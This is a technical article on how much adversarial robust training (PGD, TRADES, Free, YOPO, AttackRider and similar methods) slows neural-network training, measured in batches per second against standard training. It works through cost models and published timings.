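# The Training Cost of Adversarial Defences: Batches per Second and the Slowdown Relative to Standard Training

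## What robust training does and what batches per second measures

Robust training methods train a neural network to keep its answer when someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. An ordinarily trained network can change its output in response to an alteration too slight for a person to notice. Robust training takes extra computing time because the program has to search for harmful alterations, or bound their effect, while the network is learning. One direct way to measure the slowdown is to count how many batches of training data each method processes per second on the same machine.

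### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it lies very close to one the network classifies correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) produced one for GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the same year. They changed the predicted class by shifting each pixel value by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

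Their explanation for why such small changes are enough starts with a unit that computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If every input shifts by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the sum changes by $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so even a small $\epsilon$ can change the sum a lot, because the shifts all push it in the same direction. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen.

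Any claim of robustness needs a limit on what the attacker may do. This limit, the perturbation budget, consists of a norm (a way of measuring the size of a change) and a radius (the largest size allowed). The most common norm in this literature is $\ell_\infty$, the largest change to any single input value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a radius of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

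### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on input $x$ with correct label $y$. Mądry and colleagues replaced that loss with its worst value inside the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

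Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of the data, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed perturbation that most increases the loss for a given network and image. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing parameters that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reducing the computation needed for adversarial training, still starts from this expression.

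Nobody has a formula for the inner maximum of a realistic network, so adversarial training approximates it with gradients. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss, and FGSM moves every pixel the full distance $\epsilon$ in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps of size $\alpha$, usually from a random starting point inside the budget, and recomputes the gradient each time:

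$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big), \qquad k = 0, \dots, K-1$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves the point back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Mądry and colleagues trained with $K=40$ steps on MNIST and $K=7$ on CIFAR-10. To check the approximation, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that PGD finds roughly the highest loss a gradient-based search can find, though they acknowledge that it doesn't rule out isolated points with much higher loss.

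Once the attack has produced $x+\delta$, the trainer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters $\theta$ at that point and updates the network as usual. It isn't obvious that this should work, since the best $\delta$ depends on $\theta$. Danskin's theorem justifies the update when the loss is smooth and the maximiser is exact. In practice neither condition holds, because ReLU units have a kink at zero and a $K$-step attack only approximates the maximiser. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell consistently.

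### Counting gradient passes

A standard update works on one batch of a few dozen or a few hundred examples. The forward pass runs the batch through the network and computes the loss. The backward pass works back through the layers to find how the loss depends on each parameter. Together, the two make one gradient pass. The optimiser then uses the result to update the parameters.

An adversarial update starts with a $K$-step attack. In each step, the program runs the perturbed batch forward, computes the gradient back to the pixels, and changes the pixels while the parameters stay fixed. It then runs one more gradient pass on the finished adversarial batch to update the parameters. Standard training needs one gradient pass per update and adversarial training needs $K+1$, so the predicted slowdown is a factor of $K+1$, which is 2 for FGSM, 8 for the CIFAR-10 setting of Mądry and colleagues,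 and 41 for their MNIST setting. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) give the same count. The attack steps have to run in sequence because each one starts where the last one ended, so extra processors can shorten each pass by splitting up the batch but can't run the $K$ passes in parallel.

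All of this extra computation happens during training. The finished network classifies a new image in a single forward pass, regardless of the training method.

### Adversarial and certified training

Any attack, including PGD, gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum, because another attack might find a higher loss. Certified training, in its most common form, instead minimises an upper bound on the loss over every allowed perturbation, so a small bound proves that the loss stays small under all of them. *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training* (Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual technique, which carries lower and upper limits from layer to layer. The slack in these limits accumulates across layers and makes the final bound loose. Other certified methods obtain the proof from the design of the network or from averaging its predictions over random noise.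 The $K+1$ count does not apply to methods that take no attack steps.

Each approach has its own measure of success. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack, and it depends heavily on which attack is used. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Many papers therefore now use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks, to make results comparable; *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.71% under it on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget. For one network and one budget, the true share of safe inputs lies between its certified accuracy and its robust accuracy.

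### Throughput, slowdown and overhead

If a training run gets through $n$ batches in $T$ seconds, its throughput is

$$R = \frac{n}{T}$$

and the average time per update is $t = 1/R$. Bertsimas and colleagues published this figure for six training methods, averaged over 46 tabular data sets from the UCI collection, with 256 examples to a batch and a network of three hidden layers of 200 units each; the averages run from 712.6 batches per second for standard training down to 4.5 for PGD training. The slowdown of a defence compares its throughput with that of standard training on the same network, batch size and hardware, and the overhead is the part of the slowdown that comes on top of the ordinary cost:

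$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{R_{\text{standard}}}{R_{\text{defence}}} = \frac{t_{\text{defence}}}{t_{\text{standard}}}, \qquad \text{overhead} = \text{slowdown} - 1$$

A slowdown of 1 therefore means an overhead of 0. Papers often don't distinguish clearly between the two. Shafahi and colleagues write that $K$-step training needs "roughly K+1 times more computation". Taken literally, that is an overhead of $K+1$, but their count gives a slowdown of $K+1$ and an overhead of $K$. At $K=1$, the literal reading gives a slowdown of 3 instead of 2.

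### The linear cost model

The $K+1$ count treats all gradient passes as equally expensive. To drop that assumption, let $a$ be the time of a standard update and $b$ the time of one attack step. Then an adversarial update takes

$$t(K) = a + bK, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{slowdown}(K) = \frac{t(K)}{a} = 1 + \frac{b}{a}K$$

and for $K \ge 1$ this equals $K+1$ only if $b=a$.

*Accelerating Adversarial Perturbation by 50% with Semi-backward Propagation* (Bu, 2022) divides a gradient pass into three parts that require nearly equal amounts of computation: the forward pass, the backward pass of the gradient through the layers towards the input, and the computation of the gradient for each layer's parameters. An update needs all three, but an attack step doesn't change the parameters and can skip the last. So $b$ should be about $\tfrac{2}{3}a$, and the slowdown about $1 + \tfrac{2}{3}K$. At $K=10$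 that is about 7.7, compared with 11 from the simple count.

Whether a program skips that work depends on its code. In PyTorch, Bu skips it with one line that switches off parameter gradients before the attack begins. He timed 50-step PGD on 16 images with a ResNet-50 and six attack libraries. With the line added, the attack took between 67% and 74% of its original time, compared with 67% in theory. Two papers can therefore report different slowdowns for the same attack and the same $K$ because of one line of code that doesn't affect the trained model's robustness.

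The constant term can also be wrong. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* itemises the computation in TRADES, a variant of adversarial training whose loss compares the network's output on the clean input with its output on the perturbed one. If a forward pass is one unit, a standard update takes 3. In TRADES, ten attack steps take 2 units each, and computing the clean output that the attack works against takes 1 more. The loss then takes 2 forward passes, and the backward pass through both takes 4 units. The total is 27 units, or 9 times a standard update. With $b=\tfrac{2}{3}a$ the linear model gives only 7.7 times, because the fixed part of TRADES is 7 units and the model's constant term is 3. For such methods the slope is still $b$, but the intercept is larger than $a$.

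These are counts of arithmetic operations. Running time also includes loading data, moving it through memory and running the optimiser, and some of this work happens once per update rather than once per attack step. Badly written attack code can also push $b$ above $a$. Both $a$ and $b$ therefore have to be measured by timing the code.

An example with invented numbers: suppose a standard update takes 10 milliseconds and the attack has $K=7$ steps.

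| | Standard training | Attack step of 10 ms ($b=a$) | Attack step of 6 ms ($b=0.6a$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per update | 10 ms | 80 ms | 52 ms |
| Throughput (batches per second) | 100 | 12.5 | 19.2 |
| Slowdown | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Overhead | 0 | 7 | 4.2 |

### Time per update, number of updates, total time

With a constant cost per update, the total time of a training run is a product:

$$T_{\text{total}} = U \times t(K)$$

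where $U$ is the number of updates. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) breaks the run time down further, into network passes per example, number of training examples and number of epochs (complete passes through the training data). The passes per example determine the time per update. The examples and epochs, together with the batch size, determine how many updates there are. Throughput is $1/t(K)$, and $U$ appears nowhere in it.

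In the earlier example with a 6-millisecond attack step, if standard training needs 30,000 updates, it takes 5 minutes. Adversarial training with the same number of updates takes 26 minutes, so the ratio of total times is 5.2, equal to the slowdown. If the robust network needs 45,000 updates before it stops improving, training takes 39 minutes and the ratio is 7.8. If it needs only 15,000, training takes 13 minutes and the ratio is 2.6. Throughput is 19.2 batches per second in all three cases.

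The training cost of a whole run can be higher or lower than throughput suggests. Mucsányi and colleagues describe $K+1$ as a minimum for this cost, since the harder problem may require more epochs. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* reduces the cost by training on fewer examples, but batches per second does not measure that saving. Counting epochs instead of updates can also mislead. Shafahi and colleagues use each batch several times in a row and cut the number of epochs by the same factor, so the number of updates does not change.

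The time per update can also change during a run. In the language-model experiments of *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), adversarial training proceeds in rounds, and the attack gets stronger each round. The paper counts the compute for training and for the search separately, and the ratio between them shifts over the rounds, so a throughput figure from an early round would be wrong for a late one.

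The slowdown compares two ways of training the same network, so it leaves out the extra training time needed for a larger one. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could fail to learn anything useful and predict one class for every input, although standard training of the same networks worked. On CIFAR-10 they made the layers ten times wider. For someone who would otherwise have trained the narrow network, both the extra width and the attack steps add training time, but the slowdown includes only the attack steps.

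Bertsimas and colleagues avoided part of the problem by training every method for the same number of updates, 5,000 on the tabular data and 10,000 on images. For a single run on a given data set, the ratio of a method's total time to that of standard training is therefore its slowdown. They trained more than 40,000 networks in all because each method needed its own search over learning rates and perturbation budgets.

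## Multi-step adversarial training: predicted and measured slowdown

If every gradient pass took the same time, training against $K$-step PGD would take $K+1$ times as long as standard training. Slowdowns measured in real training runs range from about half that figure to slightly above it. Part of the difference comes from the attack code. The rest depends on how much of a standard update's time is spent outside gradient passes and on how fully one batch uses the GPU.

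### Published timings

*Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU* (Zhan, Wang and Xiong, IJCAI 2025) illustrates the slowdown with a WideResNet-34-10, an image classifier with 46 million parameters. Training it on CIFAR-10 took 45.22 hours with PGD and 3.88 hours without. These times come from *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), which reports them as 2,713 and 233 minutes, a slowdown of 11.6 times. The attack used $K=10$ steps, so the predicted slowdown is 11 times.

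That looks like good agreement, but Zhang and colleagues also timed the attack with 3 and 5 steps, at 1,134 and 1,574 minutes, and the three runs together are harder to explain. A straight line fitted to them gives

$$T(K) \approx 451 + 226K \ \text{minutes}.$$

The slope is close to the 233 minutes of the standard run, as if each attack step took as long as a whole standard update. The intercept should also be near 233 minutes but is almost twice that. Each attack may take a large fixed time in addition to its steps, or the standard run may have had fewer epochs than the 105 of the PGD runs. The paper doesn't report the number of epochs in the standard run. If it was lower, 11.6 is a ratio of total times for runs of different lengths, and the slowdown per batch is smaller. If an attack step took two thirds as long as a standard update, as it should when the code skips the parameter gradients,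 a standard run of 105 epochs would have taken 339 minutes and the slowdown at $K=10$ would be 8.0. If the whole intercept were the time for standard training, the slowdown would be 6.0.

Xiao and Zheng (2019) provide a cleaner comparison in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure*. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs both ways on the same type of GPU. Standard training took 56 minutes and adversarial training took 460, which is 8.2 times as long. They don't state $K$ for this run, but they used the original authors' code for the methods they compared against, and Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps on CIFAR-10. If this run also used 7, the predicted slowdown is 8.

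The lowest ratios come from Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. They timed PGD training of a small convolutional network on MNIST, with 30 images to a batch, at six values of $K$ from 1 to 40. The time per epoch fits a straight line closely:

$$T(K) \approx 5.4 + 2.65K \ \text{seconds}.$$

They treat the fixed 5.4 seconds as the time for a standard epoch, so each attack step takes 0.49 times as long as a standard update, and training with 40 steps takes 20.5 times as long as standard training instead of 41. If an epoch covers all 60,000 MNIST training images, throughput falls from about 370 batches per second to 18. Zhang and colleagues had estimated that 40-step training takes about 40 times as long as regular training, but they hadn't timed it against a standard run.

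| Timing | Network and data | $K$ | Predicted slowdown | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 4 | 4.9 |
| | | 5 | 6 | 6.8 |
| | | 10 | 11 | 11.6 |
| Xiao and Zheng | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 7 (inferred) | 8 | 8.2 |
| Johnson and Rim | Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| | | 10 | 11 | 6.0 |
| | | 40 | 41 | 20.5 |

### What lowers the ratio

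By Bu's count, an attack step that skips the parameter gradients should take about two thirds as long as an update. Johnson and Rim measured a lower ratio, 0.49, so something else must add time to the standard update but not to the attack steps. The optimiser is a likely cause. Adam, which they used for their other training runs, has to revise all of the network's more than six million parameters after each batch of 30 images, while an attack step changes only the images. With a larger batch, the optimiser would take up a smaller share of the update time, and the ratio should rise towards the predicted two thirds.

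Data loading can have a much larger effect. Most training programs prepare the next batch on the processor while the GPU works on the current one, so an update takes as long as the slower of the two. Suppose preparing a batch takes 30 milliseconds and each gradient pass takes 10. Standard training then needs 30 milliseconds per batch, while ten-step adversarial training needs 110 for its 11 gradient passes, a slowdown of 3.7. With a fast enough loader, standard training drops to 10 milliseconds and the slowdown rises to 11, although adversarial training takes as long as before. A low slowdown can therefore simply mean that the standard run was inefficient.

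The time an attack step takes also depends on which network the attack runs through. Xiao and Zheng proposed a defence that alters every image by attacking a small, fixed network and then trains the ResNet-18 on the altered images. It takes 13 attack steps per batch, but the whole run lasted 82 minutes, only 26 more than standard training. Each of the 13 steps therefore added about 2 minutes to the run, compared with about 58 for each step through the ResNet-18 in their ordinary adversarial training (again assuming $K=7$). The defence also has to alter images in the same way when the finished network is in use, so classifying 10,000 images took 17 seconds instead of 4.

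One can also lower the ratio for a whole run without making any adversarial update faster. In Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, training starts with some epochs on unmodified images and switches to adversarial training for the rest. They report cutting training cost by 8 to 25%, with robustness comparable to or better than that of adversarial training from the start. If a share $f$ of a fixed number of epochs is standard, and the adversarial slowdown is $s$, the saving is

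$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right).$$

At a slowdown of 8, running 9% of the epochs as standard training saves 8% of the training time, and running 29% saves 25%. Throughput differs between the standard and adversarial phases, so an average over the whole run doesn't show the throughput of either.

### What raises it: TRADES and other extra loss terms

Extra loss terms make the final update of an adversarial batch more expensive than a standard one. TRADES, for example, asks for a correct answer on the clean image and a similar answer on the perturbed one:

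$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} C\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output, $C$ measures how far two outputs differ, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

By the operation count given earlier, ten-step TRADES needs the equivalent of 27 forward passes per batch and plain PGD training with the same attack steps needs 23, so TRADES should take about 1.17 times as long. One of the 4 extra passes is in the attack and the other 3 are in the update. Zhan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with both methods on three image data sets. TRADES took 1.14 times as long as PGD training on CIFAR-10 (185 minutes against 162), 1.16 times as long on CIFAR-100 (193 against 166), and 1.23 times as long on Tiny ImageNet (417 against 340), which has larger images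 and 200 classes. Since the extra passes occur once per batch, they add a smaller fraction to the training time as the number of attack steps $K$ grows.

Defences for tasks other than classification can add more computation. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiased Dual-Invariant Defense for Adversarially Robust Person Re-Identification*, train networks to find the same person in photographs from different cameras. Their attack moves an image's features (the numbers by which the network compares images) away from those of the same person and towards those of the person who looks least similar. They also train a second network to tell clean features from perturbed ones, while the main network learns to make the two indistinguishable. This requires passes over both clean and perturbed images, as in TRADES, and also updates to the second network. They use an image generator to add images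 of people who appear rarely in the data. The generator is trained outside the robust training loop, so batches per second would not include the time this takes.

### Idle GPU capacity and AttackRider

A GPU executes a network as a long series of small programs called kernels. Starting each kernel takes a little time, however much data it processes, and allocating memory and synchronising add further fixed delays. To measure how much these delays matter, Zhan and colleagues timed a ten-step attack on growing numbers of images. The time hardly changed at first, because the GPU had spare capacity, but beyond a certain amount of data it rose in proportion to the number of images.

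They call this amount the overhead throughput and express it in batches of 128 images. (Despite the name, it is an amount of data and has nothing to do with batches per second.) They measured it for two networks on two sets of hardware:

| | Four RTX 6000 Ada GPUs | One RTX 4090 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 11 million parameters | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| WideResNet-34-10, 46 million parameters | 3.0 | 0.125 |

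With the ResNet-18 on four GPUs, attacking 768 images takes about as long as attacking 128. With the WideResNet on one GPU, fixed overhead dominates only up to 16 images, so an ordinary batch already keeps the hardware busy. The two columns differ in the number of GPUs as well as their type. Four GPUs sharing a batch of 128 evenly get only 32 images each, and they also have to wait for one another. The values aren't very precise, since one has to judge from a curve where the time "starts to increase faster".

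Attacking fewer images may not save time when the GPU is underused. BulletTrain attacks only part of each batch, which should make it faster than attacking every image, but on the four-GPU server it took 173 minutes to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 162 for ordinary PGD training. Attacking the smaller set of images took about as long as attacking the full batch, and choosing the images took extra time.

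AttackRider, the method that Zhan and colleagues propose, goes the other way and attacks more images at once. It reads $b$ batches and runs a single $K$-step attack on all of them together. It then shuffles the perturbed images, divides them into $b$ batches of the original size, and updates the network once on each. The network gets as many updates as before, but the program pays the fixed cost of an attack only once for every $b$ updates. If $T_{\text{atk}}$ is the time of an attack and $T_{\text{upd}}$ the time of an update, the speedup is

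$$\frac{b\,T_{\text{atk}} + b\,T_{\text{upd}}}{T_{\text{atk}} + b\,T_{\text{upd}}}.$$

This holds as long as the $b$ batches together stay within the overhead throughput. For ten-step PGD, Zhan and colleagues estimate that an attack takes ten times as long as an update, which gives a predicted speedup of 4.13 at $b=6$, but they measured 3.42.

| Method and data, with ResNet-18 | Batches per attack | Minutes before | Minutes after | Speedup | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
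|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 162 | 47 | 3.42 | 46.72% → 46.77% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 185 | 65 | 2.86 | 48.72% → 48.82% |
| BulletTrain, CIFAR-10 | 5.3 on average | 173 | 58 | 2.98 | 45.58% → 45.01% |
| PGD, Tiny ImageNet | 2 | 340 | 228 | 1.49 | 16.15% → 15.90% |

The gain is smaller on Tiny ImageNet because its larger images fill the GPU sooner, which limits packing to two batches. On Jannis, a tabular dataset, packing six batches cut PGD training from 29 minutes to 11.

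Zhan and colleagues did not time standard training, but one can estimate it from their results. For PGD on CIFAR-10, let $A$ be the total time spent on attacks without packing and $U$ the total time spent on updates. Training took 162 minutes without packing and 47 minutes with six batches packed, so $A+U=162$ and $A/6+U=47$, which gives $A=138$ and $U=24$ minutes. With these values, the predicted times for packing two, three, four and five batches are 93, 70, 59 and 52 minutes. The reported times are 92, 70, 58 and 52, so the split between attacks and updates is probably about right.

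An update on finished adversarial images involves the same work as a standard update, so 24 minutes is a reasonable estimate of standard training time. On that basis, ten-step PGD had a slowdown of about 6.8 on this server, well below the predicted 11, and AttackRider reduced it to about 2. With 391 batches per epoch and 120 epochs, these times correspond to roughly 33 batches per second for standard training, 4.8 for PGD and 17 for PGD with AttackRider. The same calculation for TRADES gives 144 minutes of attacks and 41 of updates. TRADES takes 23 minutes longer than PGD, with 6 of them in the attack and 17 in the update, close to the one-to-three split in the operation count.

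Packing can in principle reduce robust accuracy, because the network changes with every update while the perturbations stay the same. By the sixth update, the images are adversarial examples for a network that is five updates old. This made no visible difference for PGD but mattered more for BulletTrain, where the attack covers only some of the images in each batch, so more batches fit into one call. With an average of 13.6 batches per attack, BulletTrain's robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.58% to 44.08%. Dividing the images back into small batches was essential. When Zhan and colleagues updated the network once on all six batches together, PGD training took only 32 minutes, but robust accuracy dropped to 42.58%. For every run they reported the network with the best PGD accuracy on the test images, which probably inflates all the scores a little, so differences of a few tenths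 of a point are not meaningful.

AttackRider depends on spare capacity, and many training runs have none. Zhan and colleagues exclude large vision and language models and training with large batches. They target small networks trained on hardware bought for bigger ones, such as a phone model that an organisation trains on its servers. Packing would save almost no time for someone training a WideResNet on a single RTX 4090.

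### Replacing the attack with a Householder expansion

Johnson and Rim remove the attack steps altogether. Their method relies on the structure of networks with ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. For a vector $z$ of such values,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z + |z|\big).$$

Taking absolute values preserves the length of $z$, so for any particular $z$ there is a mirror reflection that turns $z$ into $|z|$. Mathematicians call it a Householder reflection and write it as $I - 2vv^{\top}$, where $v$ is a vector of length 1 pointing along $z-|z|$. Substituting it gives

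$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = (I - vv^{\top})\,z.$$

For a given input, each layer of ReLUs therefore only removes the component of $z$ along one direction. Expanding the whole network this way gives a fixed linear part (plus constants) and a correction that depends on the input. In a network with $M$ linear layers, the correction can act along at most $M-1$ directions. Johnson and Rim propose that small adversarial perturbations mainly exploit these directions.

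They tested this on the MNIST network, where the expansion picks out seven directions among the 784 pixel dimensions. AutoAttack fooled the undefended network on 28.01% of test images at their perturbation budget. When they removed the part of each perturbation lying along the seven directions, this rate fell to 9.20%. Removing the part along seven random directions lowered it only to 25.42%.

For training, the program takes the difference that the ReLUs make at layer $\ell$ and passes it through the remaining layers with their ReLUs switched off:

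$$\phi_\ell = A_M A_{M-1}\cdots A_{\ell+1}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_\ell) - z_\ell\big)$$

Here $A_{\ell+1},\dots,A_M$ are the remaining linear layers with their constant terms. The result $\phi_\ell$ is a change in the network's class scores. For each layer, the training loss includes a penalty if adding $\phi_\ell$, scaled by a random number between $-1$ and $1$, moves the scores away from the network's own prediction. Training shrank the $\phi_\ell$ vectors by a factor of about 100. The program never computes a gradient with respect to the pixels, and each update needs only one backward pass. The forward pass needs more computation, by a factor that grows with the number of layers.

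An epoch took 12.7 seconds on the same GPU and at the same batch size as the PGD timings, a slowdown of 2.4 relative to the 5.4 seconds of a standard epoch. Setting $5.4+2.65K$ equal to 12.7 gives $K\approx 2.8$, hence the claim that the method takes as long as 2.8 PGD steps. The method is 8.7 times faster than 40-step training. Johnson and Rim computed each $\phi_\ell$ separately, although the calculations overlap, so better code might reduce the time further. The time per epoch doesn't include selecting the final network from 25 random initialisations by validation accuracy.

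The robustness results are much more limited. Johnson and Rim set the budget as a fraction of the image's own $\ell_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squared pixel values), and they tested only on MNIST. Their method matches 40-step PGD training up to a budget of 0.012 and 3-step training up to 0.02. At such small budgets there is very little to defend against:

| Accuracy under AutoAttack | Standard training | Householder method | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
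|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget 0.012 | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
| Budget 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| Budget 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| Budget 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim expect the decline because the expansion describes the network only near the original image. They give no results at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, where they say neither their method nor PGD training at their chosen budget produces a useful network. They also do not claim that the method works on larger images.

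The Householder method trains 8.7 times faster than 40-step PGD, but PGD with fewer steps gives most of the same speedup. By the paper's fitted line, its 3-step PGD baseline takes 13.4 seconds per epoch, barely more than the Householder method's 12.7. The 3-step baseline also produces a clearly more robust network at perturbation budgets of 0.075 and above.

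## Reusing gradients and attacking fewer examples

PGD training uses only the last gradient pass on each batch to update the parameters. Free adversarial training and YOPO also use the attack passes to train the network. Selective methods attack only part of each batch. With any of these methods, the reported speedup depends on which definition of "a batch processed" is used.

### Free adversarial training

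The backward pass of a standard update already reaches the first layer, and extending it to the pixels takes very little extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues do this on every update, so one backward pass gives both the parameter gradient and the input gradient.

One pass allows only one attack step, so they train on the same batch $m$ times in a row. In each replay, the program runs the batch forward with its current perturbation $\delta$, runs one backward pass, and then changes both the parameters and the perturbation:

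$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the learning rate, and both gradients come from the network as it was before the update. The network changes after every attack step, unlike in PGD training. After $m$ replays the program loads a new batch and keeps $\delta$, so each new image starts with a perturbation built for an unrelated image. Training runs for $1/m$ of the usual number of epochs, so it makes as many updates as standard training.

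Shafahi and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-32-10 and a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale:

| Training | Minutes | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 780 | 95.01% | 0.00% |
| Free, $m=2$ | 816 | 91.45% | 33.92% |
| Free, $m=4$ | 800 | 87.83% | 41.15% |
| Free, $m=8$ | 785 | 85.96% | 46.82% |
| Free, $m=10$ | 785 | 83.94% | 46.31% |
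| PGD, $K=7$ | 5,418 | 87.25% | 45.84% |

Free training with $m=8$ took less than 1% longer than standard training, while PGD training took 6.9 times as long. Against a PGD attack with ten random restarts, the Free network scored 46.33% and the PGD network 45.53%. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), a ResNet-18 trained with the Free method scored 44.34% against AutoAttack, about six points below the best PGD training in those tests.

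Replaying a batch could harm learning even without an attack, because the network sees the same few images many times in a row. To check this, Shafahi and colleagues trained standard networks with replay. Accuracy dropped a little for small $m$ and sharply for large $m$, but at $m=16$ it was still above the PGD network's 87.25%, so replay alone probably doesn't explain the drop to 85.96% at $m=8$.

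On CIFAR-100, Free training with $m=8$ took 780 minutes and reached 25.88% under 20-step PGD, compared with 22.76% for seven-step PGD training. The PGD runs on this data set also fit the linear cost model remarkably well. Training took 2,053 minutes with two attack steps and 5,157 with seven, which gives

$$T(K) \approx 811 + 621K \ \text{minutes},$$

and standard training took exactly 811 minutes. Each attack step therefore took about 0.77 times as long as a standard update.

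### Updates, replays and new batches per second

Suppose a GPU runs 20 gradient passes per second, whatever the training method. Free training with $m=8$ then makes 20 replays per second, each with a parameter update, but processes only $20/8=2.5$ new batches per second. Seven-step PGD training also processes 2.5 new batches per second, because it spends eight passes on each.

| Per second | Standard training | Free, $m=8$ | PGD, $K=7$ |
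|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient passes | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Updates | 20 | 20 | 2.5 |
| New batches | 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Slowdown, counted in updates | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Slowdown, counted in new batches | 1 | 8 | 8 |

So Free training has either no slowdown or the same slowdown as PGD training, depending on whether we count updates or new batches. Counting updates gives the right ratio of total times only if the program divides the number of epochs by eight. A standard run of 200 epochs with 391 batches each makes 78,200 updates, which takes 65 minutes at 20 updates per second. Free training makes the same number of updates in 25 epochs and also takes 65 minutes. PGD training for 200 epochs takes 8.7 hours, and so would Free training for 200 epochs.

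The saving therefore depends on the claim that 25 epochs with eight replays train the network as well as 200 epochs of PGD training. The CIFAR results support this for PGD attacks at test time.

### YOPO: attacking through the first layer

YOPO, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, makes most attack steps cheap. A perturbation of the pixels affects the rest of the network only through the output of the first layer, $f_0(x+\delta)$. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

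$$\nabla_\delta L = J_0(x+\delta)^{\top} g,$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output and $J_0$ is the matrix of derivatives of that output with respect to the pixels. Computing $g$ requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, while $J_0$ involves only one layer. PGD recomputes both at every step. YOPO computes $g$ once, holds it fixed for $n$ attack steps that use only the first layer, and then computes it again. It does this $m$ times per batch, so YOPO-5-3 takes 15 attack steps with five full passes.

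Holding $g$ fixed makes the later steps less accurate, because $g$ would change as the image changes. If the first layer is a plain convolution, $J_0$ is constant, so all $n$ steps point in the same direction and amount to one longer step, cut off at the edge of the budget.

Each full pass also gives a parameter gradient, and YOPO adds up these gradients to update the parameters once per batch. Zhang and colleagues note that with $n=1$ the method is essentially Free training with the updates postponed to the end of the batch. They postpone the updates because they found that accumulating momentum (the optimiser's running average of past gradients) across replays of one batch led to serious overfitting. In the example above, Free training with $m=8$ would make 20 updates per second, while YOPO with $m=8$ and $n=1$ would make 2.5 for nearly the same computation.

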